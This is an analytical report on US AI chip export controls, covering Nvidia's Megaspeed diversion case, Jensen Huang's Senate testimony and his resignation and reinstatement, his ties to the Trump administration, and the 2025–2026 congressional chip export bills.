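On 3 December 2026, Huang testified to the Senate Banking Committee that "computers are being smuggled [into China] with our chips in it" (CBS News, *5 key takeaways from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony today*). He could have learned this after first claiming that there was no evidence. But Singapore police had arrested three men in February 2025 over shipments of Nvidia technology, so the claim was careless at best. Senator Elizabeth Warren called it a lie at the hearing (Hendrix 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*).

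Huang was less clear about Megaspeed. He said he didn't believe it had diverted chips, but acknowledged that it might have done so in 2025. CBS News calls this an apparent contradiction, though someone can doubt an allegation and still investigate it. Nvidia says it has no proof against Megaspeed and is still looking.

His main defence was that smuggling happens far down the supply chain, among Nvidia's customers' customers' customers. That fits the Shanghai rack well, since Nvidia supplied Gigabyte, which supplied a Malaysian company, and the rack then somehow reached Shanghai. It is a poor defence of Nvidia's conduct towards Megaspeed, which Nvidia had made an official partner, inspected and banned. Nvidia can also control its partners when it wants to, as it did in late November 2026 when it told them to stop shipping AI servers to four South-East Asian countries.

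Huang also said that "no company alone can stop smuggling". Malaysia, for example, has no specific law against physically re-exporting chips. Its trade minister has asked Nvidia to name its Malaysian buyers and share its records on them.

### Other ways to assign responsibility

The current knowledge test can discourage companies from writing down their suspicions. Nvidia's no-sell list was a sensible precaution, but it also shows that the company had seen a red flag. If Nvidia knowingly let the later shipments go ahead, prosecutors could argue that it had reason to expect diversion. Nvidia could reply that officials had interviewed Alice Huang themselves and still hadn't blacklisted Megaspeed, and a jury might find that persuasive.

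Governments could instead require checks like those of banks, which have to identify a customer's owners, understand its business and watch for transactions that don't fit. Similar checks on Megaspeed would have revealed its origins in 7Road and its debt to Alibaba, and given Nvidia good reason to count every box, but they would not have proved that Megaspeed was breaking the law. Banks also tend to drop small customers in risky countries because vetting them costs too much, and honest neoclouds could suffer the same way. The November rule already requires some of these checks for data centres.

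Banks must also report suspected crimes to the government, whereas US export rules mostly let sellers decide whether to report. A reporting duty would have required Nvidia to tell BIS in June 2025 that Megaspeed was keeping some boxes from its inspectors. BIS could then have warned the server makers, perhaps in time to stop the November shipment. But BIS was already investigating, and its staff reportedly faced limits on what they could ask. Reports would be more useful if they also went straight to the Justice Department.

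Under strict liability for diversion, a seller would owe a fine for any of its chips that turned up in China, however careful it had been. Gigabyte or Nvidia would owe one for the Shanghai rack, regardless of what either company knew. The rule would change less in the Megaspeed case, where the government would still have to prove that chips left Malaysia. It could also discourage companies from looking for diverted chips, unless companies that reported them owed much smaller fines.

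The fines would have to be large too. Suppose a chip sells for $40,000, of which $30,000 is profit, and the fine for diversion is twice the price, or $80,000. If investigators catch every diverted chip, a seller that cares only about money will refuse a customer when the chance of diversion is above 37.5 per cent, because 0.375 × $80,000 = $30,000. If they catch one in ten, the expected fine is at most $8,000, and the seller will accept anyone. Prison and lost export rights add to the deterrent, but even strict rules don't work well unless someone finds the diverted chips.

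BIS already had a simpler remedy, which was to blacklist Megaspeed. If it had done so in June 2025 and the listing had covered foreign-made chips, every supplier would have needed a licence for the later shipments, and none could have claimed ignorance. BIS took 17 months to blacklist the company. The case therefore seems to show a failure to use the existing law at least as much as a weakness in that law.

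### Nvidia's new compliance posts

About three dozen of Nvidia's 42,000 employees work on trade compliance, according to the New York Times. Nvidia's latest quarterly sales, annualized, come to roughly $13 billion for each of them. The newspaper also found that since 2022 Nvidia had spent more on lobbying in Washington than on expanding the team. Yet the researcher Gregory Allen said that in spring 2025 four Nvidia executives told him about checks that they claimed made smuggling impossible.

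Teter oversaw both compliance and lobbying, but after questioning him and Huang, Meeks concluded that Nvidia "had no real person in charge" of export compliance, according to Daily Sabah's *Nvidia lawyer says alleged Chinese spy sought job at chipmaker*.

Suzanne Nora Johnson chairs the oversight committee that the board set up while Huang was out of office. The committee will meet at least four times a year and consult outside experts. The trade compliance and national security teams now report to it as well as to the chief executive (The Vanguard USA's *Nvidia Board Forms National Security, Export Control Panel* (2026)).

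After Huang's return, Nvidia announced three senior posts. A chief compliance officer will cover export controls and all other compliance, and a vice-president for global intelligence and national security will assess the risks of customers and products. The third post is a chief security officer, according to Business Today's *Nvidia creates new security and compliance roles*.

A separate compliance chief could have been useful in 2025, when the executive who banned sales to Megaspeed also managed Nvidia's relations with Washington. But Engadget's *NVIDIA's new chief compliance officer will report directly to Jensen Huang* notes that Nvidia first said the new officer would report to a board committee, then said the officer would report to Huang and the full board. Reporting to Huang could make it harder for the officer to investigate matters that involve him.

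The governance adviser Adrian Balfour told Reuters that the critical question was who could hire and fire the compliance chief and set the chief's pay, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia puts new compliance chief under CEO Jensen Huang, raising governance concerns*. Nvidia hasn't said who can. The board committee gives staff a way to bypass Huang, but it may meet only every three months, and $787 million worth of chips reached Megaspeed in one three-month period.

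## Jensen Huang's access to presidents, and his removal and return

Nvidia announced on 23 November 2026 that its board had reinstated Huang, eleven days after he resigned as chief executive. President Trump took credit for the reinstatement. Huang had spent almost two years building a personal relationship with Trump, whereas Joe Biden's officials had written their chip rules over Nvidia's objections.

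### Nvidia's standing under Biden

Biden's officials issued three rounds of chip restrictions, in 2022, 2023 and January 2025. The Justice Department also considered an antitrust case over Nvidia's dominance of AI chips, according to the Ukrainian technology site Mezha, but it didn't bring one before Biden left office.

In September 2024, Huang joined other technology executives at a White House meeting on AI data centres. But he seems to have had far less personal contact with Biden than he later had with Trump.

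Nvidia had not lobbied hard either. Two former employees told the New York Times that Huang was a "reluctant lobbyist" who used to consider government affairs trivial, in a report that The Telegraph India ran as *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang wins US chip sales reversal, boosts AI dominance*. The company's lobbying budget was still small in 2024. Its poor results under Biden therefore came partly from its late start and partly from an administration that put security ahead of sales.

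### Trump's remark about breaking Nvidia up

At an AI summit in Washington on 23 July 2025, Trump said he had once wanted to split up Nvidia to create more competition. Mukherjee quotes him as saying, "I said, 'Look, we'll break this guy up,' before I learned the facts here." According to Mezha, Trump's advisers told him that rivals would need at least ten years to catch up, even if Huang ran the company badly. Trump added that he then met Huang and understood why.

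Mukherjee treats the story as proof of Huang's influence, but by Trump's account the advisers had already talked him out of breaking up Nvidia. A president also can't break up a company by himself. The Justice Department would have had to persuade a court that Nvidia had broken competition law, which usually takes years.

The remark is better evidence that Trump had no settled opinion of Nvidia when he took office, so people who reached him early had a good chance of shaping his view. His goodwill could also protect Nvidia from an antitrust case, though outsiders would struggle to tell whether it had.

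### How Huang reached Trump

Huang first met Trump as president on 31 January 2025, days after DeepSeek's success alarmed the American industry. The American Conservative's *Trump's Big Bet on Jensen Huang* reports that Huang and David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser, were among the first to offer Trump a plan for competing with China. Their plan was to remove obstacles to American companies. Sacks remained a useful ally to Huang because he favoured some chip sales to China and worked in the White House.

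An official told the magazine that Trump always wants to build relationships with chief executives himself. Frequent texts and calls followed. The podcaster Joe Rogan says that Huang and Trump once called him from the White House to talk about cage fighting. In August 2025 Huang drew and signed a diagram for Trump showing how tariffs could hold back American chip production, according to a Wall Street Journal report published in Mint, *With billions at risk, Nvidia CEO buys his way out*.

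Besides the Gulf trip, Huang joined Trump's state visit to Britain in September 2025, according to The Straits Times' *Trump's ties to Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang in the spotlight*. In March 2026 the White House put him on its 13-member science and technology council. Trump invited him to China at the last minute that May, and Huang boarded Air Force One during a refuelling stop in Alaska. In September 2026 he signed the White House's voluntary accord on AI safety. He also got "a seat at the table" for Xi Jinping's visit to Washington that month, by Senator Elizabeth Warren's account in Hendrix's transcript.

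A chief executive can argue about export rules much more easily on private calls and long flights than at council meetings or signing ceremonies, but those private conversations leave less evidence. According to Truthout's *Huang Claims He Wasn't Aware Trump Had Tens of Millions Invested*, Representative Gregory Meeks says Huang told House members that he regularly deletes his text messages. Meeks thinks the deleted messages probably included some with the president.

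Mint reports that after Trump agreed to allow H20 sales to China in July 2025, Chinese officials froze an inquiry into an earlier Nvidia deal, hoping that Huang would keep lobbying Washington. The Chinese government could reward or punish Nvidia according to what Huang achieved in the White House, though that doesn't mean he took instructions from Chinese officials.

### The donations

Warren listed three payments in her opening statement on 3 December 2026. Scripps News' *'You sold out your country'* reports the answers Huang gave under oath when other senators asked him about them.

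| Warren's claim | Huang's answer | Other evidence |
|---|---|---|
| $1 million from Huang for Trump's inauguration | "I believe we did", when asked about Nvidia | – |
| $1 million from Huang to dine at Mar-a-Lago | He attended but didn't pay | Press reports of the price of a seat |
| $25 million from Nvidia for the White House ballroom | Confirmed | Documents obtained by the Washington Post |

The inauguration gift is very likely real, though it seems to have come from Nvidia rather than Huang himself. Inaugural committees must report such gifts to the Federal Election Commission, so a false figure would be easy to expose. The dinner payment is doubtful. Huang says Trump invited him after hearing that he was in Florida to receive an award, and a reported price doesn't show that every guest paid it.

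The ballroom gift is the largest and best documented. Huang told House members on 1 December that the White House had asked for it, according to IBTimes UK's *NVIDIA CEO Says White House Asked for $25M Ballroom Gift* (2026). Nvidia asked to remain anonymous, and the White House left the company off the public donor list. Huang nevertheless told reporters in October 2025 that he was "delighted to be part of it", according to Newsmax's *Nvidia's Huang 'Delighted' to Back White House Ballroom Project* (2025). He called the contribution small and didn't give the amount.

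It was small for Nvidia, about half an hour's revenue at the latest rate, but five times what the company reported spending on lobbying in all of 2025.

The Post's documents date the pledge to October 2025, after the H20 licences and before the H200 decision, so it probably had nothing to do with the H20 licences. No public evidence shows that it bought the H200 approval. In early November the White House was still refusing to let Nvidia sell Blackwell chips in China, according to Space Daily's *Nvidia shares fall as CEO dashes hopes for China chip sales* (2025). Nvidia says its support was independent of its business interests.

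Apple also pledged $25 million, and companies with federal contracts, or their executives, supplied half of the $333 million raised, according to Mint's *Nvidia, Apple among donors to Trump's $400 million White House ballroom project*. When so many large companies give, a gift may not earn special favour, but a refusal could stand out. This makes the White House's request at least as troubling as Nvidia's decision to donate, especially since officials were deciding which products Nvidia could sell when they asked it for money.

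### The suspicions about Alice Huang

On 29 October 2026 the New York Times reported that US officials had concluded that Alice Huang, Megaspeed's former head, was a Chinese intelligence asset. Further reports revealed her affair with Jensen Huang. He testified that it lasted from late 2024 to early 2026, according to The Straits Times' *Takeaways from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's grilling by US senators* (2026). During that time, Megaspeed was buying billions of dollars' worth of Nvidia's chips and Jensen Huang was advising Trump on exports to China.

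Secretary of State Marco Rubio reportedly told Trump about the intelligence in May 2026, on the way to China. Head Topics' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang Resigns Amid Spy Allegations Involving Alice Huang* (2026) cites a New York Times report that this was at least Trump's second warning in seven months. If so, the earlier warning may have come before Trump approved the H200 in December 2025. Reuters couldn't confirm the warnings. Trump said he hadn't needed to act on the intelligence. Huang testified that Trump didn't mention Alice Huang to him until the affair became public.

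The evidence against her is disputed. China's foreign ministry called the allegations "groundless speculation", and Attorney General Todd Blanche said on 12 November that the Justice Department had reached no conclusion. Business Standard cites a Washington Post report that a memo by Rubio presented a CIA report in stronger terms than the original.

Singapore's police found insufficient evidence that Alice Huang had made false declarations about server purchases, according to The Straits Times' *Police probe into Alice Huang found insufficient evidence of offences* (2026). They gave her a stern warning for playing down her role at Megaspeed, and Singapore barred her from returning. But the police weren't investigating her for espionage, so their finding does little to confirm or dispel the American suspicions.

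Huang told senators he didn't believe he had given her sensitive information. He denied giving her unsupervised access to his phone and computer, but said he "needed to be more careful". He also said nobody had raised concerns with him about Megaspeed, even though his general counsel had banned sales to it in June 2025. On his lawyers' advice, he hadn't told federal authorities about the relationship, according to Republic World's *Jensen Huang Denies Trump Helped His Return as Nvidia CEO*.

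### The resignation and the return

Huang resigned on 12 November. Harvey Jones, who became chairman, told investors on 17 November that the board did not intend to take Huang back. The next day Jones told employees that the board had accepted the resignation because of Huang's "lack of candour". Directors questioned, among other things, how open Huang had been with them about Megaspeed.

In a podcast interview released on the day of the resignation, Trump said Huang should go if the woman was a spy, and he later suggested Apple's former chief executive Tim Cook as a replacement, Voice of America reports. By 16 November he said he wouldn't mind Huang returning. Nvidia's shares fell nearly 14 per cent on 20 November, and by then the company had lost about $2.7 trillion in value since early October.

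That weekend Trump asked Vice President JD Vance to help bring Huang back. Huang testified that Vance called him and offered the board access to the administration, which would assure the directors that Huang's return posed no national security risk and that the Justice Department had no evidence that he had broken the law. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who had earlier wanted an outsider, now said of Huang, "he's on the outside now."

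The board voted unanimously to reinstate him. Nvidia's regulatory filing dates the decision to 22 November, according to Business Standard, and the company announced it the next day. In the announcement, Nvidia said the board was confident about national security because of "input from senior levels of the United States government". Trump said in an interview reported by WSB Radio, "The board decided to do what we wanted them to do." Nvidia's shares rose 31 per cent on the day of the announcement.

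These assurances were weak. The Justice Department was still investigating Megaspeed, so the government may have had no evidence of a crime only because it hadn't finished looking. The board's own inquiry into whether a foreign intelligence service had targeted Huang was also unfinished. On the security question, the directors relied on an administration whose president had publicly asked them to rehire Huang.

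Trump's motives seem to have been at least as much financial and political as personal. On 12 November he had been willing to see Huang replaced, and he pushed hardest after the shares collapsed. He admitted that the market's losses had "probably" affected his thinking. Nvidia is such a large part of the stock market that a president who measures his success by share prices has reason to protect it, whoever runs it.

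The rescue also puts Huang in Trump's debt. Huang told senators he didn't believe the president expected anything in return, but he may now find it harder to refuse the next request for money or criticise a tariff.

### Officials who own Nvidia shares

Trump also had money of his own at stake. Federal disclosure forms give values in broad bands, so the estimates are wide.

| Date | Estimated value of Trump's Nvidia shares |
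|---|---|
| End of 2024 | $615,000 to $1.3 million |
| End of 2025 | $13 million to $58 million |
| End of August 2026 | $13 million to $62 million |

The last figure comes from the Washington Post, as reported in The Straits Times' *Trump's Nvidia stake ballooned to as much as US$62m* (2026). Nvidia's share price rose far less than tenfold in 2025, so most of that year's increase must have come from purchases. CBS News' *Trump owned millions in Nvidia stock as he pressed chip giant* (2026) counts more than 100 Nvidia trades between January 2025 and September 2026, and estimates that Trump's holding gained between $1.3 million and $14.8 million on the day Huang returned.

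The White House says independent managers run the portfolio to track stock indexes, and that neither Trump nor his family can influence the trades. If so, Trump isn't trading on inside knowledge, but he still has a conflict of interest, because he can know from his own disclosures that he owns the shares, and his decisions can raise their value. The Daily Beast's *Trump Cuts Big Breaks for Businesses He Has Stakes In* (2025) notes that his children manage the trust that holds his assets, whereas most presidents since the 1970s have used blind trusts or government bonds.

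In January 2026, Trump's accounts bought up to $1 million of Nvidia shares days before the Commerce Department formally eased the export rules, according to Newsbomb's *Washington Post* (2026). Warren asked Bessent in June to consider whether the trade needed investigating. But Trump had announced the H200 sales in December, so investors already knew the main news.

Warren said that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's family "evidently" holds Nvidia shares. Cantor Fitzgerald, the financial firm his sons control, did report about a million shares, worth $228 million, at the end of September 2026, but it held them for clients. Nvidia doesn't appear in Lutnick's own disclosures. Several senior advisers in his department reported selling large positions in 2025.

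Federal law forbids most officials to take part in decisions that affect their own finances, but it exempts the president and vice president. Richard Painter, who was chief ethics lawyer in George W. Bush's White House, told CBS News that Trump's intervention was "a huge conflict of interest". Personal profit probably wasn't Trump's main motive. Even the highest estimate of his gain that day is about a quarter of 1 per cent of the $6 billion fortune Forbes attributes to him, and he had much more to lose politically from a market crash. Huang said he hadn't known Trump owned any Nvidia shares.

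### What access explains

| Decision | Did it favour Nvidia? | Huang's contact with Trump | Main alternative explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| H20 ban, April 2025 | No | Dinner at Mar-a-Lago days earlier | Alarm about DeepSeek |
| End of the AI Diffusion Rule, May 2025 | Yes | Gulf trip the same week | Objections from many companies and allies |
| H20 reversal, July 2025 | Yes | Oval Office meeting days earlier | Trade talks with China |
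| Refusal of Blackwell sales, autumn 2025 | No | Months of lobbying | Advisers' security warnings |
| H200 approval, December 2025 | Yes | Meeting five days earlier | Trade talks; Huawei's progress |
| Remote-access rule, November 2026 | No | Two calls after he resigned | The Megaspeed scandal |

Huang was in contact with Trump around the time of all six decisions, but three of them went against Nvidia. Trump had another reason to agree in the cases Nvidia won, and faced strong security objections or a scandal in those it lost. Access therefore probably helped Huang most when the president's advisers disagreed, as they did over the H200. It also got Trump to consider Huang's requests, including the unsuccessful one for Blackwell.

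AMD won similar concessions on China, even though its chief executive, Lisa Su, has had a much less public relationship with Trump. This makes it harder to credit Huang alone for these policies. Either they didn't depend on his friendship with the president, or AMD benefited from that friendship too.

Their friendship did not spare Nvidia's customers from new restrictions in November 2026. Trump's administration put the remote-access rule into effect on 19 November, days before he and Vance secured Huang's return, and it blacklisted Megaspeed on the day Nvidia announced that return.

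## Chip export bills in Congress, 2025 and 2026

Huang's access to Trump helped Nvidia less once lawmakers tried to write export controls into law, because a president can't repeal a law by himself. In December 2025, Nvidia and the White House kept one such measure, the GAIN AI Act, out of the annual defence bill. A year later, congressional leaders agreed to include three other export control measures in the next defence bill.

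### Why chip measures travel in the defence bill

Most bills fail because Congress never votes on them. A standalone bill needs floor time in both chambers, and in the Senate it usually needs 60 of the 100 votes to end debate. For example, the House passed the Remote Access Security Act in January 2026, but it then stalled in the Senate, according to Tom's Hardware.

The defence bill has passed every year for half a century, so lawmakers attach measures to it that might never get a vote alone. A president who wants to block one of them has to veto the whole bill. Trump did that in December 2020, and Congress overrode him. Some measures have little to do with the armed forces. *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (Gold, 2026) describes one attempt to add such a measure.

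A company that opposes a measure can try to stop it at four stages:

1. In committee. The armed services committees write each chamber's version, but export controls belong mainly to the Foreign Affairs Committee in the House and the Banking Committee in the Senate, whose leaders expect a say.
2. On the floor, where members can propose amendments but don't always get a vote on them.
3. When senior members merge the House and Senate versions into one text, mostly in private.
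4. At the White House, which can lobby the negotiators and threaten a veto.

The merging stage probably suits a company best, because it only has to persuade a few people, who can drop a measure without a recorded vote. Even a measure in both versions may be dropped. In November 2026, House Armed Services Committee chair Mike Rogers doubted that "right to repair" reforms would survive, although both chambers had included them (Defense Daily's *HASC Chair Rogers Casts Doubt On 'Right To Repair' Reform*). Business groups direct their lobbying at these few people. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Letter to Congress on the Fiscal Year 2027 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026) is addressed to Rogers and the three other leaders of the armed services committees.

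### What the GAIN AI Act required

Senator Jim Banks's GAIN AI Act, which Nvidia had blamed on AI "doomers", would have required chipmakers to offer their advanced AI chips to American customers before selling them to China or other countries under US arms embargoes. A supporter quoted in Bloomberg Government's *AI Chip Export Limits on Nvidia Gain Support Before Senate Vote* (2025) summarized the bill as "serve American buyers first; verify no domestic backlog or capacity harm".

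The effect would have depended on how scarce chips were. Suppose Nvidia can make 100,000 chips in a quarter, and a Chinese company wants 30,000. If American customers want 80,000, Nvidia can sell the Chinese company only 20,000, and if they want 120,000, it can sell the company none. The condition on capacity could have blocked more sales, because an older chip that no American wanted might still use memory and packaging that could have gone into a newer one.

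Microsoft and Amazon, two of Nvidia's largest customers, supported the bill, which would have given them priority over their Chinese rivals in buying chips, according to Transport Topics' *Nvidia’s Lobbying Pays Off in AI Export Fight*.

Nvidia argued that the bill would restrict competition worldwide and wasn't needed, because the company would never deprive American customers of chips. If no American customers were waiting for chips, the bill would have required little of Nvidia beyond paperwork. But Anthropic and Chris McGuire described supply as tight that year, which suggests some were.

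Nvidia's better objection was that big customers order chips many months ahead, so a growing market nearly always has a backlog of orders, even when every customer gets its chips on time. If officials had counted those orders, a rule about priority would have worked as a ban on sales to China.

### How the measure came out of the bill

The Senate included the GAIN AI Act in the defence bill it passed in October 2025, but the House version didn't contain it, so negotiators had to decide whether to keep it. The White House sided with Nvidia and lobbied against the measure. At the time, it was deciding whether to allow exports to China of the H200, a chip the measure would have covered.

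Huang came to Washington on 3 December and met Trump and Republican senators. Outside the office of the House Speaker, Mike Johnson, he told reporters he was in town to "answer questions about AI". Bloomberg Law's *Nvidia Scores Lobbying Win as Congress Rejects Chip Export Bill* (2025) reported just before 1 p.m. that day that lawmakers had left the measure out. They had probably decided before most of his meetings took place, so the earlier lobbying by Nvidia and the White House explains the omission better than his visit does.

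Trump approved the H200 sales five days later, and that month he signed the defence bill, which did not include the GAIN AI Act. The H200 rule of January 2026 adopted part of Banks's idea by barring exports that would reduce the production capacity available to American customers. A rule suited Nvidia better than a law, because BIS can change its own rule and wrote this one to allow certain chips into China.

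The bill's supporters turned to other proposals, including the SAFE Act, which would have put the existing limits on sales to China into law. Banks joined Elizabeth Warren, a Democrat, in sponsoring the AI Overwatch Act in the Senate.

### The bills of 2026

The version of the AI Overwatch Act that the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved in January 2026 would require the Commerce Department to notify Congress before licensing advanced chips for China. Lawmakers would then have 30 days to block the sale with a joint resolution. Congress reviews large arms sales in much the same way. Because the president can veto such a resolution, lawmakers would usually need two-thirds of both chambers. Congress has never stopped an arms sale this way, so the review would mainly create delay and publicity.

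The revised version also bans some sales outright. Eastland reports that it is meant to keep Blackwell-class chips out of China for at least 18 months, or until about June 2028 if the bill became law in December 2026. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes the ban in the November draft as permanent. The negotiators may have shortened it, or the 18 months may be a minimum that officials can extend.

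Trump has repeatedly said that China shouldn't get Blackwell or the newer Vera Rubin chips, so the ban wouldn't change his current policy. But it would stop him from reversing that policy, and in 2025 he said he was open to selling China a weakened Blackwell. The older H200 seems to fall outside the ban.

The other two measures are the Chip Security Act, which would require checks on where exported chips are, and the Match Act, which concerns the machines that make chips. Under the Match Act, American officials would first negotiate with allies such as the Netherlands and Japan, and the administration would then have to impose its own controls on foreign toolmakers. The act would not directly restrict Nvidia's sales, and it might help the company by hindering Huawei's expansion, which Huang says he fears. The Dutch toolmaker ASML has more to lose, because it expects about 20 per cent of its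 2026 revenue to come from China.

The Remote Access Security Act would let the Commerce Department regulate the renting of chips over the internet. It would also make BIS's November 2026 rule on such rentals much harder to challenge in court. The negotiators seem to have left the bill out of the package, but the AI Overwatch Act now has provisions on remote access.

### The argument for a clean defence bill

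Opponents wanted Congress to pass a defence bill without any of these measures. In Townhall's *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA* (2026), a former congressman recalls voting for the defence bill of 1998, which put commercial communications satellites under the same export rules as missiles. Congress had acted on reports that American companies might have helped China improve its rockets. Foreign manufacturers responded by building satellites without American parts and advertising them as free of American controls, and the American industry lost business.

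He thinks chips could go the same way. He notes that Huawei shipped 572,000 AI accelerators in China in the first half of 2026, up from just over 300,000 a year earlier. Export controls probably contributed to that growth, but so did Beijing's own limits on imports of American chips.

The comparison with satellite export rules works better for the Chip Security Act than for the AI Overwatch Act. The satellite rules annoyed customers worldwide, and the Chip Security Act would also affect buyers in friendly countries, while the AI Overwatch Act is aimed at China and a few other countries. European companies could also build enough satellites to replace American ones, whereas Huawei still can't make enough chips for China. But the satellite case is a fair warning about putting controls into law, because Congress didn't let the president relax those rules until the defence bill for 2013, more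 than 14 years after it passed them.

### The negotiations of 2026

The House Armed Services Committee approved its version of the fiscal 2027 NDAA on 4 June (Roll Call, *Fiscal 2027 NDAA approved by House Armed Services Committee*, 2026). The Senate's version gained the AI Overwatch Act in July and eventually contained all three measures. By mid-October the full House had passed its bill, but the Senate's was still the committee text (Cooper and Burke, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate*, 2026).

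Nvidia again turned to the White House at the end of September, when it and AMD were asking the administration to press Congress to drop the export provisions, according to a Politico report relayed by Asianet Newsable. They mainly opposed the AI Overwatch Act and wanted changes to the Chip Security Act. They argued that overly broad restrictions could speed up China's own chip development. Huang was due to meet Trump and Speaker Johnson at the White House the day the report appeared.

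The White House didn't do what the companies asked. On 9 November Brian Mast revealed that the White House had added the provisions on Chinese use of overseas data centres. Mast, a Florida Republican, chairs the House Foreign Affairs Committee and sponsors the AI Overwatch Act. The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026) reports that officials also gave technical advice on the Match Act but endorsed none of the bills. Also on 9 November, Hakeem Jeffries, the House Democratic leader, promised to work to keep the chip provisions in the final text. Johnson later supported adding chip restrictions too.

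Tim Scott, chair of the Senate Banking Committee, was the last lawmaker who had to agree. People familiar with the talks told Eastland that he did so on 3 December, shortly before he opened the hearing with Huang. Huang's answers to the senators therefore can't have affected the decision, though his interview with House members two days earlier might have.

The bills changed little in these last talks, but toolmakers won one concession. They would need American permission to service restricted machines in China, rather than being banned outright from doing so.

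As of 4 December 2026, Congress had not published the final text. Both chambers still had to vote on it, and Trump had to sign it. In 2025, too, the press learned the deal's terms from unnamed people before the text came out, and those reports proved right. The three measures will probably become law, but details such as the length of the Blackwell ban are less certain.

### Nvidia's new position and the exchange with Banks

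On 30 November, with the negotiations nearly over, Nvidia softened its public position, saying it trusted Congress and the administration to set "appropriate limits" on the types and quantities of chips that can go to countries of concern. Hindustan Times' *Nvidia tightens export controls ahead of CEO Jensen Huang’s Congress grilling* calls the announcement a major policy shift.

Nvidia also supported a law to back BIS's rule on remote access. In July it had warned that the Remote Access Security Act could harm its business, but by late November BIS's rule was already in force, so a law would do much less harm. Nvidia did not endorse the AI Overwatch Act.

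Nvidia also said it had always supported "first and best access to leading US chips" for American and allied customers, according to Business Standard's *Nvidia tightens AI chip export controls a day before Huang's testimony*. A company can choose to give American customers priority and still oppose a law requiring it. But claiming to have "always" supported such access was bold in front of the senator whose bill Nvidia had fought.

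At the hearing on 3 December, Huang said the best chips should go to American companies. Banks replied that Nvidia had spent $5 million and hired dozens of lobbyists to "pressure me to abandon" his bill, and asked whether Huang now supported it. He also reminded Huang that he had called the bill "detrimental" to the United States. Huang said he didn't know the details of the bill and didn't recall the remark, which he had made to reporters at the Capitol a year earlier.

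Banks exaggerated the cost of the campaign, since $5 million is roughly what Nvidia spent on all its lobbying in 2025. Huang's answer was still surprising, because his company had fought the bill for months and he had criticised it himself.

### What changed between the two years

In both 2025 and 2026, the chip export measures reached the Senate's version of the defence bill, and Nvidia wanted the White House to help remove them. The outcomes differed when Congress merged the House and Senate versions.

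| | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| White House | Lobbied against the GAIN AI Act | Added language to the AI Overwatch Act but endorsed nothing |
| Scandal | None | Reports about Alice Huang and Megaspeed from 29 October |
| Control of Congress | Republican | Republican until 3 January 2027, then Democratic |
| Other companies | Microsoft and Amazon in favour | AMD sought changes along with Nvidia |
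| Nvidia's public position | Opposed | Left the limits to Congress from 30 November |
| Chips affected | All advanced AI chips for China | Mainly Blackwell and newer |

The change in the White House's position probably mattered most. In 2025 Trump was about to approve sales of the H200, and a law giving Americans priority could have blocked them. In 2026 the main ban in the AI Overwatch Act covered chips he already refused to sell, and Nvidia had stopped shipping the H200 anyway. Republican leaders could therefore support the act without defying him.

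The scandal may have caused part of that change. Sponsors of all three bills cited it within days, and it made Nvidia awkward to defend. But no public record shows when the White House began drafting its remote-access language, and if drafting began before 29 October, the scandal explains less of the change.

Democrats won majorities in both chambers in the midterm elections of 3 November. The new members can't vote on this defence bill, but if the negotiators drop the measures, Jeffries, who is due to become Speaker in January, could bring back stricter versions. The election therefore gave more bargaining power to Democrats such as Warren, who had already backed the GAIN AI Act in 2025.

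Lobbying by other companies explains little, since Microsoft and Amazon supported the GAIN AI Act and lost, and there is no sign that they pushed harder in 2026. Nvidia's shift came too late to explain much either, because the White House and the leaders of both parties in the House had already changed position before 30 November. Nvidia was more likely adapting to a defeat it expected, though its statement may have made the final agreement easier to reach.

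The scandal, the election and news of the White House's new position all came within two weeks, so these causes can't be separated by comparing only two cases. The comparison would be easier if the same bill had come up in both years, or if a scandal had occurred while the White House still opposed the measures. It also leaves out any bills that lawmakers never proposed because they expected Nvidia to defeat them.

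## Does a single dominant vendor make compute easier or harder to govern?

The Chip Security Act and the AI Overwatch Act would apply to every maker of advanced AI chips, but most of those chips are Nvidia's. Nvidia could therefore help a government considerably by cooperating, or delay it by resisting. The evidence so far suggests that Nvidia's dominance makes controls technically easier to build but politically harder to impose. Much of the technical advantage comes from other companies in the supply chain and would remain if Nvidia lost its lead.

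### Why concentration should help

The argument that concentration makes compute easier to govern goes back to *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry et al., 2024). It argues that compute is easier to govern than data, algorithms or skilled people, partly because it is easy to detect, withhold and count. A few companies also dominate the main steps in chipmaking, so a government needs help from only a few firms. The paper put Nvidia's share of data-centre GPU design at over 90 per cent.

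Later papers extend the argument. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) compares chips with the goods that nuclear exporting countries agree to control. Each of those goods has between 6 and 59 manufacturers, while many steps in the chip supply chain have only one. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) estimates that inspectors would have to watch fewer than 20 chip factories. *The Closing Window* (2026) calls this concentration a "governance asset" and recommends that governments preserve it, partly by keeping chipmaking machines out of countries that are unlikely to accept inspections later.

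These works are mostly about manufacturing, but a dominant chip designer also offers governments some advantages. Nvidia's sales records show who first bought its products. It can certify the secret keys used to authenticate its chips, and it writes the software customers need to run them. A government that persuades Nvidia to use these powers can reach chips in dozens of countries without negotiating with each government.

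A new hardware feature would also spread quickly. AI chips probably last three to six years, but sales have grown so fast that the last two years' shipments provide most of the world's AI computing power, according to Epoch AI. If Nvidia built a better location check into its next design, chips with that check could provide most of its installed computing power about two years after the design replaced older ones. Smugglers could still trade older chips.

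### The limits of Nvidia's reach

Nvidia's records often don't show who ends up using its chips, because other companies assemble most of the servers. Epoch AI cites an estimate that servers Nvidia packaged itself brought in about 20 per cent of its data-centre revenue in 2023. To trace the rest, an investigator would also need records from companies such as Dell and Supermicro.

Nvidia's tracking software reaches even fewer chips. Huang said that by October 2025 Nvidia had shipped four million Hopper and three million Blackwell GPUs outside China. Fleet Intelligence covered about 100,000 GPUs in November 2026, equal to about 1.5 per cent of that total, and Nvidia has sold millions more since.

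The new requirement for neoclouds outside the United States will raise that number, though probably not to a majority. Five large American companies owned 71 per cent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025. Foreign neoclouds share the other 29 per cent with xAI, the American neoclouds, Chinese companies and everyone else. Google owned the most of any company, mainly because of its TPUs, according to Epoch AI, and Nvidia's decisions don't affect those chips.

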